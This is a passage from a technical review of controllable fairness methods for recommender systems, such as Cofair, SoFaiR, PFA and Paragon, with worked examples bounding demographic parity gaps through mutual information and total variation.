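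$$s_u = S(e_u), \qquad p_u^{(t)} = P^{(t)}(e_u), \qquad e_u^{(t)} = O\bigl([s_u;\, p_u^{(t)}]\bigr)$$

All fairness levels share the layer S, and each level t, from 1 (loosest) to T (strictest), has its own adapter P^(t). The output layer O combines the results of S and P^(t) into a new representation, which the recommender uses to compute scores as usual. To change the strictness, the operator switches to another adapter. The system doesn't need the user's gender at that point.

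An extra level takes up very little memory. Chen and colleagues use five levels and representations of 64 numbers. Each adapter is a single-layer network, so it has about 4,200 adjustable numbers, compared with about 620,000 in the user and item vectors for their film dataset.

An adversary, D, reads the new representation and estimates the probability that the user belongs to each group. The fairness loss for one user is the logarithm of the probability that D gives to the true group:

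$$L_{fair}^{(t)}(u) = \ln D\bigl(a_u \mid e_u^{(t)}\bigr)$$

If the adversary is 90% sure of a woman's gender, her loss is −0.11. If it is only 50% sure, her loss is −0.69, so lower values mean that the representation hides gender better. The full objective is

$$\min_{\Theta}\,\max_{D}\;\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[L_{rec}^{(t)} + \lambda_t\, L_{fair}^{(t)}\Bigr] \;+\; \beta\sum_u\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\ln\Bigl(1+e^{\,L_{fair}^{(t+1)}(u)\,-\,L_{fair}^{(t)}(u)}\Bigr)$$

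where Θ stands for the three kinds of network, L_rec is the usual loss for pairs of clicked and unclicked items, and L_fair without a user is the sum over all users. Training alternates between making the adversary better at guessing and making the representations harder to guess from.

For each user, the last term penalises a loss of fairness from one level to the next. Suppose the adversary is 70% sure of someone's gender at level 2. If it is 60% sure at level 3, the penalty is ln(1 + 0.6/0.7) = 0.62, and if it is 80% sure, the penalty is 0.76. The penalty never reaches zero, so it discourages losses of fairness without forbidding them. Chen and colleagues argue that fairness still improves steadily for every user. They also argue that the adversary's loss bounds the demographic parity difference, but the objective contains no ε.

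The weights λ_t rise from level to level by a formula:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\left[1 - \frac{L_{fair}^{(t)} - L_{fair}^{(t+1)}}{L_{fair}^{(t)}}\right] = \lambda_t + \eta\,\frac{L_{fair}^{(t+1)}}{L_{fair}^{(t)}}$$

The aim is to give more weight to a level that has not improved enough on the one before. With the losses as defined, the formula seems to do the opposite. Both losses are negative, so their ratio is positive and the weight always rises, but it rises more for a level that has already improved. If the average loss moves from −0.5 to −0.6, the weight rises by 1.2η, and if the loss stays at −0.5, the weight rises by only η. Neighbouring levels usually have similar losses, so the weights rise in nearly even steps. These weights aren't multipliers in the sense used earlier, because no limit determines when training stops raising them.

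### What the five levels deliver

The experiments used MovieLens-1M (a million film ratings by 6,040 users) and a sample of Lastfm-360K (2.3 million listening records of 48,386 users), with gender as the sensitive attribute. Every film rating, even one star, counted as a positive example. The two base models were BPR, which is matrix factorisation trained on pairs, and LightGCN, which also passes information between users and items that have interacted.

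Chen and colleagues compared Cofair with three adversarial methods, ComFair, FairRec and FairGo, and with AFRL, the method described earlier that lets each user choose which attributes to protect. They retrained each of these four methods for every point on its curve, but trained Cofair only once. Two datasets, two base models, two accuracy measures and two fairness measures gave 16 comparisons. Cofair had the best trade-off in 15 of them and the second best in the other.

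The 16 comparisons come from only four pairings of data and base model, so they are not 16 separate successes. Chen and colleagues also criticise methods that take a limit before training but did not compare Cofair with one. The results therefore do not show how much accuracy an operator who already knows the limit would lose by using Cofair.

The most detailed figures come from a test that removed one component at a time, on a dataset not named in the table. Accuracy is measured by NDCG@10, which divides the total for a list of ten items by the total for the best possible list. Each relevant item adds 1/log₂(1 + k) to the total, where k is its position. If a user's two held-out films appear at positions 3 and 8, the total is 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82. The best possible list would have them at positions 1 and 2, for a total of 1.63, so the score is 0.50.

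| Version | DP@10, level 1 | DP@10, level 5 | NDCG@10, level 1 | NDCG@10, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Cofair | 0.271 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.191 |
| No shared layer | 0.283 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.195 |
| No adapters | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| No adaptive weights | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| No per-user term | 0.273 | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

From level 1 to level 5, the full version lowers DP@10 by 30% and NDCG@10 by 5%. Level 4 achieves most of the DP@10 reduction with little loss of accuracy, with DP@10 at 0.202 and NDCG@10 at 0.199. Moving from level 4 to level 5 lowers DP@10 by another 6% and NDCG@10 by 4%.

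Without adapters, all five levels are identical, since nothing else in the network depends on t. Without adaptive weights, they barely differ, presumably because every level then has the same weight. Fixed weights that rise from one level to the next might do just as well, but Chen and colleagues didn't test them, so this doesn't prove that the weights need to adapt.

They conclude that the shared layer and the per-user term both improve fairness, because DP@10 is higher at every level without them. But the same level number need not be equally strict in different versions of the model. Without the per-user term, level 5 has a DP@10 of 0.207 and an NDCG@10 of 0.203, which is both fairer and more accurate than levels 1, 2 and 3 of the full model. The per-user term seems to spread the levels more evenly and extend the range of DP@10 down to 0.189, with some loss of accuracy along the way.

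The range depends on choices made before training. A higher starting weight makes all levels fairer on average but brings them closer together, while a larger η spreads them out and reduces accuracy. An operator who needed a DP@10 of 0.15 on this dataset would have to train again. Chen and colleagues also added their levels to each of the four rival methods, and the combinations covered a wider range of fairness than the originals, with a similar or better trade-off.

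Training time is the other half of the case. Cofair took 7 to 36 epochs (passes through the training data), against 40 to 216 for the rivals, though each epoch took about twice as long as the fastest rival's. Multiplying the two gives these times in minutes:

| Method | BPR, MovieLens | BPR, Lastfm | LightGCN, MovieLens | LightGCN, Lastfm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComFair | 4.1 | 11.3 | 7.8 | 53.6 |
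| FairRec | 2.2 | 38.6 | 21.3 | 86.4 |
| FairGo | 18.4 | 25.4 | 21.9 | 81.1 |
| AFRL | 2.7 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| Cofair | 0.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 16.5 |

Chen and colleagues describe the epoch counts as those needed for five fairness levels. If so, Cofair is fastest in three settings and slower than AFRL in the fourth. If the other methods' counts cover only one level each, their total training times are five times as long, and Cofair is fastest in all four settings. Either way, retraining on datasets of this size takes hours at most, so the argument for avoiding it to save time depends on much larger systems.

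### Cutting a representation to fewer bits

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2022), in *SoFaiR*, replace the fixed set of levels with a setting β that can take any value from 0 to 1. Their encoder turns a person's record into several numbers between 0 and 1 and writes each one in binary, with up to 8 bits. The number of bits that remain visible is

$$a(\beta) = 8\,\bigl(1 - \tanh(h\beta)\bigr)$$

where h is a value that the network computes for that entry. In their example the entry is 0.7 and h is also 0.7. At β = 0 all 8 bits are visible and the entry reads 0.699. At β = 0.5 there are 5 bits, which give 0.6875, and by the same formula β = 1 leaves 3 bits, or 0.625. A stricter setting keeps the leading bits as they were and hides the rest.

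A code with fewer bits can still reveal gender, because the remaining bits could be the ones that encode it. SoFaiR therefore gives the decoder the sensitive attribute along with the bits, so repeating gender in the bits wastes space. The argument rests on the identity that Gupta and colleagues use, I(z;u) = I(z;x) − I(x;z|u). For a given quality of reconstruction the last term is fixed, so the shortest code also leaks least. When Gitiaux and Rangwala withheld the attribute from the decoder on the Adult dataset, the area under the curve of leakage against reconstruction error rose from 0.32 to 0.58, where lower is better.

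Training repeatedly draws a new β at random, so one model learns the whole range of β. The bits most closely related to the sensitive attributes end up in the tail, where a strict setting hides them first. The operator can also see what information is lost as the setting tightens. On the Adult dataset, the representation first lost detail about working hours, then about relationship status and type of occupation, and last about marital status.

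Training a single model for 16 settings took 5 hours on an ordinary processor for a set of shape images, against 79 hours for 16 separate models. (The paper's text gives 8 and 137 hours, which seem to add together the times for two alternative processors.) The single model did slightly better than the separate ones on Adult, with an area of 0.32 against 0.35 (lower is better), but worse on health records (0.62 against 0.56) and clearly worse on the images (0.21 against 0.14). Gitiaux and Rangwala estimated the leak with trained classifiers, which can miss part of it, and they did not test a recommender.

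Anyone who gives representations to outsiders can loosen the setting later by releasing more bits, but can't tighten it, because a customer who has already received all 8 bits still has them.

### Changing the lists and leaving the model alone

Re-ranking is a simpler way to postpone choosing the strictness. The trained model keeps producing the same scores, and a second step applies the constraint when it makes the lists. In Singh and Joachims' linear programme, which works this way, ε is an input to the solver, so an operator can change it between page views. Unlike a level number, ε is a limit in the units of the measure.

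Sakata and Fukuchi describe how little computation the adjustment can take in classification, using FairBayes, a 2024 method. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants and approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. Raising the cutoff to 60% for the group with more approvals and lowering it to 40% for the other narrows the gap in approval rates. A binary search finds the smallest shift that brings the gap within ε, and takes only about 20 tries even with a million applicants.

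The drawback is that the lender must know each applicant's group and openly hold the two groups to different standards. Adjusting a finished model can also lose more accuracy than training it to meet the limit. Sakata and Fukuchi try to train the model's features so that changing the thresholds later loses less accuracy. On real datasets, their method beat plain FairBayes and came close to methods that retrain for every limit.

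In recommendation, a re-ranker can only use the items it receives, as in the film experiment of Ge and colleagues. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) adds that the re-ranker's results also depend on the quality, diversity and scores of those items. User-side measures such as DP@10 are a further difficulty. DP@10 depends on all users' lists together, so a single list can't show whether a limit is met, and the re-ranker would have to keep track of what both groups have already received.

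Some re-rankers set a limit on the loss of accuracy rather than on unfairness. *The Attention Market* (2026) compares how fair methods are to items after tuning each to keep NDCG above 99% of the original model's. An operator can easily accept such a rule, but it doesn't guarantee sellers any level of fairness.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, propose a method between re-ranking and retraining. They freeze the recommender and train a small network, PFA, that adds a correction to each score. The operator sets a target share of exposure for each group of sellers, and changing the target requires retraining only the small network. Some of their results for lists of 20 items are shown below, with the re-ranker CPFair for comparison. The Gini index is 0 when all sellers get the same exposure and approaches 1 when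 one seller gets nearly all of it. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of exposure divided by its mean.

| Dataset | Method | NDCG@20 | Gini | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty | Original model | 0.100 | 0.726 | 2.07 |
| | CPFair | 0.093 | 0.643 | 1.56 |
| | PFA | 0.094 | 0.628 | 2.25 |
| Amazon Movies & TV | Original model | 0.114 | 0.773 | 1.97 |
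| | CPFair | 0.094 | 0.647 | 1.51 |
| | PFA | 0.107 | 0.640 | 1.75 |
| RateBeer | Original model | 0.495 | 0.942 | 4.82 |
| | CPFair | 0.391 | 0.873 | 3.00 |
| | PFA | 0.428 | 0.847 | 4.76 |

PFA loses 6% of accuracy on the two Amazon datasets and 13% on RateBeer. That is less than CPFair loses, but too much to call negligible, as Li, Cheng and colleagues do. Whether PFA is fairer than the original model depends on the measure. It has the lowest Gini index throughout, but on Amazon Beauty its coefficient of variation is higher than the original model's. The coefficient of variation is sensitive to a few very large values, so the biggest brands probably kept a great deal of exposure while the rest became more equal.

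Oddly, the target would also give an average seller in the middle 60% only a third as much exposure as one in the top or bottom 20%, because each of these three groups gets a third of the total.

### Models that take the trade-off as an input

A single network can also learn the whole range of trade-offs if it is trained on many of them. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes three designs: the model can take the chosen trade-off as an extra input, a second network can generate the model's parameters from that trade-off, or the system can blend several trained models.

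YODO, a method by Han and colleagues, trains two sets of parameters together, ω₁ for accuracy and ω₂ for fairness, and blends them as (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂. Each training batch uses a random α between 0 and 1, so that every blend gives a usable model. On four tables of personal records, training took 36% longer on average than training one ordinary model, and the parameters needed twice the memory. The resulting curves mostly matched those of 20 separately trained models. Input-based designs can also need extra capacity. Sakata and Fukuchi cite results in which such a network had to be about twice as wide to match separate models.

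Chen, Li and colleagues built a re-ranking system called CMR in 2023 for the shopping app Taobao. A re-ranking model can take up 50 gigabytes, so CMR's second network generates only the model's last few layers. One of the system's adjustable goals is a minimum share of exposure for a chosen group of items. In a live test, moving each goal's weight from 0 to 1 changed the corresponding result by 1.4% to 7%. These changes were small partly because the system picked 10 items from only 20 candidates.

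Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024) report the strongest results of this kind in *Paragon*. They train a base recommender, freeze it, and train many small adapters, each for a different balance of accuracy and diversity. They then use the adapters' parameters to train a diffusion model, the type of model that generates images from random noise. The diffusion model generates an adapter for a new balance in about 2.5 seconds, while training one took between 47 and 304 seconds. The comparison excludes the time spent preparing the original adapters and the diffusion model.

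Shen and colleagues measured how closely the results followed those of retraining as the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With SASRec, a widely used base model, the correlation in accuracy was 0.99 on MovieLens-1M, 0.89 on Amazon food reviews and 0.998 on data from an electronics shop. For CMR, the correlations were 0.89, −0.70 and 0.88, so putting more weight on accuracy tended to make CMR less accurate on the food data. On the same data, a standard re-ranking rule for diversity had a correlation of only 0.13.

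Fairness played a small part in these tests. On MovieLens-1M, Paragon had only two fairness settings, fair and unfair, so the generator never had to produce an intermediate level. The fair setting gave a smaller difference in NDCG@10 between men and women, with little change in accuracy or diversity. *PreferRec* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) conditions a re-ranker on each user's preferences, but only for accuracy, diversity and novelty. Cofair's five levels remain the most direct test of graded fairness between groups of users.

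### Which attribute, and how strictly

Researchers use the word "controllable" both for choosing which attribute to protect and for choosing how strictly to protect it. AFRL lets a user specify that age may affect the recommendations but gender must not, and then removes gender as thoroughly as its training allows. With Cofair, an operator can choose how thoroughly to remove gender, but can't switch to removing age instead.

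The person who runs a prediction is well placed to choose which attributes to treat as sensitive, because that often depends on the prediction's purpose. In an example from Gitiaux and Rangwala, gender belongs in a prediction of heart disease but not in a prediction of whether a patient will pay the bill. An operator or regulator is more naturally placed to decide how much inequality is tolerable, because measures such as DP@10 describe whole groups.

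Offering both choices multiplies the settings. With three attributes, each either unprotected or protected at one of five levels, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and a separate adapter for each would lose the efficiency of Cofair's design. ConGater, the method in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (2024), needs only one number per attribute, between 0 and 1, set when the model is in use. The number controls how strongly small gates added to a language model hold back information about that attribute. Controlling each attribute separately may have the same weakness as using separate adversaries, though. Even if gender and age are each well hidden, the representation could still show who is a young woman.

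## Does a limit on information limit the disparity in rankings?

A limit on the representation is set in nats, but a regulator will usually want to know how far apart women's and men's results can be. The limit does cap this gap, though much more loosely than the number suggests. With two equally large groups, a limit of 0.1 nats guarantees only that their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by less than about 0.45. The cap also applies to top-ten lists if the system computes each user's list from that user's representation alone, but it doesn't apply to the exposure of items or sellers.

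### From the representation to a gap in scores

Suppose a representation sorts users into three types, and the type is all that a job site knows about a user:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Men | 30% | 40% | 30% |

If the site shows an advert only to type 1, it reaches 50% of women and 30% of men, a gap of 0.20. No other rule produces a larger gap. Showing the advert to types 1 and 3 leaves the gap at 0.20, but showing it to types 1 and 2 removes the gap. If the site gives types 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, the average score is 0.71 for women and 0.61 for men, a gap of 0.10.

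The figure of 0.20 is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. Call it T, and let p₁(z) and p₀(z) be the probabilities of representation z in groups 1 and 0. For any score G(z) between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_1[G] - \mathbb{E}_0[G] = \sum_z G(z)\,\bigl(p_1(z) - p_0(z)\bigr) \;\le \sum_{z:\,p_1(z) > p_0(z)} \bigl(p_1(z) - p_0(z)\bigr) = T$$

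The sum is largest when G is 1 wherever group 1 is more common and 0 everywhere else. Swapping the groups gives the same limit in the other direction, so the demographic parity difference is at most T, and that first rule reaches this limit. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) bases its training method, LAFTR, on this inequality.

The cap on the difference between the groups' average scores depends on the range of the scores. For star ratings from 1 to 5, the cap is 4T. The raw dot products of matrix factorisation have no fixed range, so the difference has no cap. For example, if some type is one percentage point more common among men, and the model scores that type 1,000 and everyone else 0, the averages differ by 10 even though T may be only 0.01.

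### From nats to total variation

Mutual information measures how far each group's representations are from those of the whole population. If π is the share of group 1 and p is the population's distribution, then

$$I(z;u) = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p) + \pi\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p)$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the KL divergence between two distributions is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. The distance between group 0 and the population is πT, because only the share π of the population differs from group 0. By the same reasoning, the distance between group 1 and the population is (1 − π)T. Substituting both gives

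$$I(z;u) \;\ge\; 2(1-\pi)\pi^2T^2 + 2\pi(1-\pi)^2T^2 \;=\; 2\pi(1-\pi)\,T^2$$

and therefore

$$\Delta_{DP} \;\le\; T \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{I(z;u)}{2\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

With equal numbers of women and men, the three types carry 0.030 nats of information about gender. The formula then gives a cap of 0.24, slightly above the true maximum of 0.20.

Gupta and colleagues explain why the data processing inequality, which researchers often used before 2021 to justify limits on information, isn't enough to limit the gap between approval rates. If the representation contains 0.1 nats of information, the inequality guarantees only that decisions also contain at most 0.1 nats. Zero information means independence, so there is obviously no gap. For any other amount, a second inequality, such as Pinsker's, is needed to convert the limit on information into a limit on the gap.

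Gupta and colleagues use a sharper one, by Toussaint. Their theorem is

$$I(z;u) \;\ge\; (1-\pi)\,f(\pi\Delta_{DP}) + \pi\,f\bigl((1-\pi)\Delta_{DP}\bigr)$$

$$f(V) = \max\left(\frac{V^2}{2}\Bigl(1 + \frac{V^2}{18} + \frac{V^4}{144}\Bigr),\;\; \ln(2+V) - \ln(2-V) - \frac{2V}{V+2}\right)$$

The theorem is correct, but as printed it is weaker than the simple chain above. Toussaint's V adds up all the absolute differences between two distributions, so it is twice the total variation distance (0.40 for the three types). The proof uses only that the parity difference is at most V, although it is also at most V/2. For small gaps, this makes the theorem about four times weaker. With equal groups, 0.1 nats would guarantee a gap of at most 0.89, which rules out very little. Replacing Δ with 2Δ on the right-hand side fixes this and makes the result slightly sharper than Pinsker's. At 0.3 nats, for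 example, the cap is 0.76 instead of 0.77.

### What a limit in nats guarantees

The table gives the cap from Pinsker's inequality for several limits, along with the largest gap that can really occur between equal groups.

| Limit (nats) | Guaranteed cap, equal groups | Largest possible gap, equal groups | Guaranteed cap, groups of 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.73 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
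| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.00125 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The middle columns are almost the same, so a better proof could not improve the guarantee much. The worst case is the yes/no entry from the earlier table of nats. At 0.10 nats, this entry matches the user's gender 72% of the time, so a lender who approves everyone with a "yes" approves 72% of men and 28% of women.

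The table is evidence against the claim by Song and colleagues that non-experts can interpret such limits, and against the statement by Xin and colleagues that an objective based on mutual information "allows for precise control". A limit of 0.1 nats looks like ten percentage points but allows a gap of more than forty. Halving the largest allowed gap requires cutting the limit to a quarter, so a stakeholder who halves the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the largest allowed gap only from 0.45 to 0.32.

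The same limit also protects a small group less. Membership in a 10% minority carries only 0.33 nats of information, so a limit of 0.30 nats allows a representation to reveal nearly all of it.

A limit on information guarantees less when there are many groups. For the 18 groups in the Health data, Song and colleagues used a limit of 0.30 nats. Suppose an entry is always "yes" for one of the two smallest groups, always "no" for the other, and random for everyone else. A decision based on that entry can have a gap of 1 between the two groups. But the entry carries at most 0.08 nats, because the two groups together make up no more than a ninth of the population. The limit of 0.30 therefore guarantees nothing about the gap between those two groups.

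A simple remedy is to let the stakeholder state the limit as a gap, ε, and have the software convert it. For two groups the limit in nats is 2π(1 − π)ε². For more than two, the corresponding formula for groups i and j is

$$I(z;u) \;\le\; \frac{2\pi_i\pi_j}{\pi_i+\pi_j}\,\varepsilon^2$$

and the software would use the pair that gives the smallest value. With 18 equal groups and ε = 0.10, this is 0.0006 nats. Such a limit would be easy to read but very hard to meet.

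### Worst cases and ordinary models

Ordinary models usually have much smaller gaps than the worst case. Song and colleagues set limits of 0.1 nats in a test with several notions of fairness, and their classifier for the Adult data had a parity difference of 0.057. Because two thirds of the people in that dataset are men, the limits guarantee only that the difference is at most 0.47.

One reason is that most classifiers aren't trained to discriminate. A model trained to predict income uses information that predicts income, which only partly overlaps with the information that reveals gender.

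The same number of nats can also allow gaps of different sizes. The entry that matches gender 72% of the time carries 0.10 nats and allows a gap of 0.44. A representation that reveals the gender of about 14% of users with certainty, and nothing about the rest, also carries 0.10 nats, but it allows a gap of at most 0.14 because no rule can treat the other 86% differently by gender. The gaps differ because mutual information gives a lot of weight to certainty about a few people, while total variation depends on how many people a rule can treat differently.

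Luo and colleagues examine this looseness in an appendix to *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, using an example from Gupta and colleagues' results on Adult. In that example, a representation carried about 0.035 nats and the measured gap was about 0.15. To guarantee a gap no larger than 0.15, the printed theorem requires at most 0.0025 nats, one-fourteenth as much. Luo and colleagues conclude that the bound is exceedingly conservative and that 0.035 nats would have been enough.

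Both parts of this conclusion need correcting. Restoring the missing factor makes the requirement 0.010 nats, so the true discrepancy is a factor of about 3.5. Also, 0.15 is a measured gap, not the largest possible one. A representation with 0.035 nats could allow a gap of up to about 0.28. The measurement therefore doesn't show that 0.035 nats would keep every later model within 0.15, which is the kind of guarantee Luo and colleagues want.

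The missing factor also made their experiment with C₁, described earlier, stricter than necessary. They used a limit of 0.0044 nats for a gap of 0.20, but that limit guarantees a gap of at most 0.10, and 0.018 nats would have been enough for 0.20. The correct limit would probably have improved the predictions only a little, because C₁ also counts useful information, and a representation limited to 0.018 nats still holds almost no information.

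Luo and colleagues also considered using total variation, T, directly, but rejected it because they knew of no function that relates it to the parity difference. No such function is needed, because T is the largest parity difference that any decision can produce. The main difficulty is measuring T, which requires the best possible adversary. FARE, the decision-tree method described earlier, can measure T by counting, and its bound of 2BA* − 1 equals the total variation distance.

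### The lemma behind Cofair

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical argument that Cofair's adversarial training limits the parity difference. They first remove the logarithms from the fairness loss, which leaves

$$L(D) = \mathbb{E}_0[1 - D] + \mathbb{E}_1[D]$$

where D is the adversary's estimate of the probability that a user belongs to group 1. Their lemma states that the parity difference is at most the largest value of L that any adversary can reach.

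This is true of every representation, however unfair. An adversary that ignores its input and gives every user the same probability c gets (1 − c) + c = 1. The largest value of L is therefore at least 1, and the gap between two averages of scores from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1. The proof considers the adversary D = 1 − G and finds that L equals the parity difference plus 1. It then loses information by using only the fact that this is larger than the parity difference.

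Subtracting 1 makes the bound useful:

$$\Delta_{DP} \;\le\; \sup_D L(D) - 1 \;=\; \sup_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_1[D] - \mathbb{E}_0[D]\bigr) \;=\; T$$

If the best adversary reaches 1.10, the printed lemma allows a gap of 1.10, while the corrected lemma subtracts 1 and allows a gap of 0.10. Madras and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, also subtract 1 in their objective.

With this correction, Chen and colleagues are right that lowering the objective limits disparity. Doing so lowers the cap on the gap, but a particular recommender's gap can still rise as long as it stays below the cap.

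Cofair trains with the logarithms of probabilities, which are never positive, so its loss can't itself be an upper bound on a gap, but a bound can be derived from it. With the best possible adversary, the average loss per user is I(z;u) − H(u), where H(u) is the entropy of the attribute, 0.693 nats for two equal groups. If the average loss for two such groups is −0.643, the representation leaks 0.05 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality the gap is at most 0.32. The theory that fits Cofair's training is therefore the chain of bounds from mutual information, which is as loose as the table above shows.

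### Weak adversaries

Both versions of the bound require the best possible adversary, and a weaker one makes the cap look lower than it is. In the job-site example, suppose an adversary can't distinguish type 1 from type 2. Together these types contain 70% of women and 70% of men, and type 3 contains 30% of each. The two groups therefore look identical to the adversary and L − 1 comes out as 0, but the site can still create a gap of 0.20 by showing the advert only to type 1.

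An imperfect adversary can still limit the disparity that simple recommenders produce. The proof by Madras and colleagues compares each classifier with an adversary that always gives the opposite answer. The bound therefore holds for every classifier whose opposite the adversary's network could compute, provided training finds the network's best setting. Cofair's adversary is a two-layer network, which could easily approximate the score of a single film, a dot product squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Whether the film reaches the top ten depends on comparisons with up to 3,705 other films on MovieLens-1M, and a small network may not be able to approximate that. An adversary could therefore bound the gaps in scores but be too weak to bound the gaps in top-ten lists.

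Even the best possible adversary would not give Cofair a useful bound either. Because the user vectors are fixed, it could look up every known user's gender, so L would be 2 and the cap on the gap would be 1. The bound is meaningful only if the encoder adds noise, as Song and colleagues' encoder does, or if the claim is restricted to a limited class of adversaries and recommenders.

### Equal scores, different lists

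Chen and colleagues prove their lemma for predicted scores, although users receive lists. They say in a footnote that they do this "without loss of generality", but lists can differ greatly even when average scores are equal, as the example of films X and Y showed. They can also differ greatly when the scores for each film are almost equal.

Take a catalogue of 20 films and these scores:

| | Films 1–10 | Films 11–20 | Average |
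|---|---|---|---|
| Every woman | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Every man | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

Here the two groups' scores for any one film differ by only 0.002. But every woman's top ten is films 1 to 10 and every man's is films 11 to 20, so DP@10 is at its maximum of 0.69. If a stakeholder limited the score gap for each film to 0.01, this system would still pass.

This system would violate a limit on the representation, because it can produce these lists only if the representation reveals everyone's gender. To apply the bound to lists instead of scores, let G(z) be 1 if a certain film is in the top ten of a user with representation z, and 0 if it isn't. G is then computed from the representation and lies between 0 and 1, so the shares of women and men who see the film differ by at most T. The film's average exposure in the two groups' lists also differs by at most T if the exposure weights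 run from 0 to 1.

The cap applies to each film separately, and every film can reach it at once. Suppose users get films 1 to 10 if they have a "yes" in the entry that matches gender 72% of the time, and films 11 to 20 otherwise. Each of the first ten films then reaches 72% of men and 28% of women, and the percentages are reversed for the other ten. All 20 films have a gap of 44 points, although the representation carries only 0.10 nats of information about gender.

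For DP@10, the data processing inequality is enough on its own. In 2023, Zhao, Wu and colleagues, in *Fair Representation Learning for Recommendation*, introduced this divergence between the two groups' lists. Imagine picking one of the ten places in a user's list at random and noting the film in it. If the groups are equally large and the shares are divided by ten, DP@10 is exactly the mutual information between that film and the user's gender. The film comes from the list and the list comes from the representation, so

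$$\text{DP@10} \;\le\; I(z;u)$$

A limit of 0.10 nats therefore caps DP@10 at 0.10, and the lists in the last example reach this cap. If the groups differ in size, the cap is I(z;u) divided by twice the smaller group's share, so it is five times as high when that share is 10%.

This makes nats a more natural unit for DP@10 than for score gaps, although DP@10 itself remains hard to read.

The inequality also works in reverse, so a measured DP@10 gives a minimum for how much information the representation leaks. FairMI, the method of Zhao and colleagues, reduces an estimate of mutual information during training but sets no limit on it. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, where about 28% of users are women, it lowered DP@10 from 0.285 to 0.138 and raised NDCG@10 from 0.194 to 0.202. If the published figures use natural logarithms and shares divided by ten, and the lists depend only on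 the user embeddings, FairMI's embeddings still reveal at least 0.08 nats about gender. If the shares were left undivided, as in the printed formula, the minimum would be only 0.008 nats. A stakeholder setting a limit on DP@10 should therefore check how the software calculates it.

### When the list depends on more than the representation

The bound on lists holds if the system computes each user's list only from that user's representation and from inputs that don't depend on the user's group, such as item vectors and random noise. It also holds when matrix factorisation adds a correction term for each user, because that term raises or lowers all of the user's scores equally. This can change average scores but not the order of the list.

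Many recommenders also remove items that the user has already bought or watched, and this does break the condition. Suppose every user has the same representation, so it carries zero nats of information about gender and everyone has the same top 20 films. If the men have already watched the first ten and the women the other ten, removing the watched films gives the two groups completely different lists, with a DP@10 of 0.69. Filters for location, age or price can have a similar effect, as can a re-ranker that uses the user's history. An operator who relies on a limit in nats would have to make it cover these inputs too, or measure the disparity in the final lists.

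### Errors and exposure

A limit on I(z;u) controls demographic parity but not differences in errors. Suppose a representation has a single yes/no entry that is unrelated to gender. The women who would benefit from an advert are exactly those with a "yes", and the men who would benefit are exactly those with a "no". Showing the advert to everyone with a "yes" reaches equal shares of women and men, but it reaches all the women who would benefit and none of the men who would. The gap in equality of opportunity is therefore 1, even though the representation carries zero nats of information about gender. Madras and colleagues handle such cases by also giving the adversary the true outcome, which bounds the gaps among people with the same outcome.

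The bound also doesn't limit disparities between groups of items. The four items used earlier include two from seller group A and two from seller group B. If all users have the same representation and see the order AABB, the representation contains no information about gender, and women and men get identical lists. Group A still gets 0.35 more average exposure than group B. Restricting the information in the user representation can't close this gap, because the gap comes from the order that everyone sees.

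Both seller groups can also get exactly the same exposure when the representation reveals every user's gender. This happens if every woman sees AABB, every man sees BBAA, and there are as many women as men. The women's lists then differ from the men's as much as four items allow.

FairMI also removes sensitive information from the item embeddings, but that information is about users' gender, such as the fact that mostly men watch a certain film. FairMI doesn't remove information about which seller group an item belongs to, so it doesn't protect a seller whose items rank low for everyone.

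## Does training reach the limit that was set?

The bounds in the last section apply only to a model that meets its limit, and training doesn't always produce one. In Ge and colleagues' film experiment, popular films made up 63% of recommendations after training, despite a cap of 40%. The standard multiplier algorithm works well on simple problems, but neural rankers lack most of the properties it depends on.

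### The algorithm in numbers

Each round of training makes two updates. If θ stands for the model's parameters and α and η are step sizes, they are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\bigl(\nabla \text{loss} + \lambda\,\nabla \text{unfairness}\bigr)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{unfairness} - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The first line moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss plus λ times the unfairness. The second line is the multiplier update described earlier, applied to the updated model's unfairness.

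Take a model with one parameter, x, which is also its unfairness. The loss is ½(x − 0.5)², so training without a limit would settle at x = 0.5. The limit is 0.20, both step sizes are 0.5, and training starts from x = 0.5 and λ = 0:

| Round | Unfairness x | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.331 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.252 | 0.354 |
| 5 | 0.199 | 0.353 |
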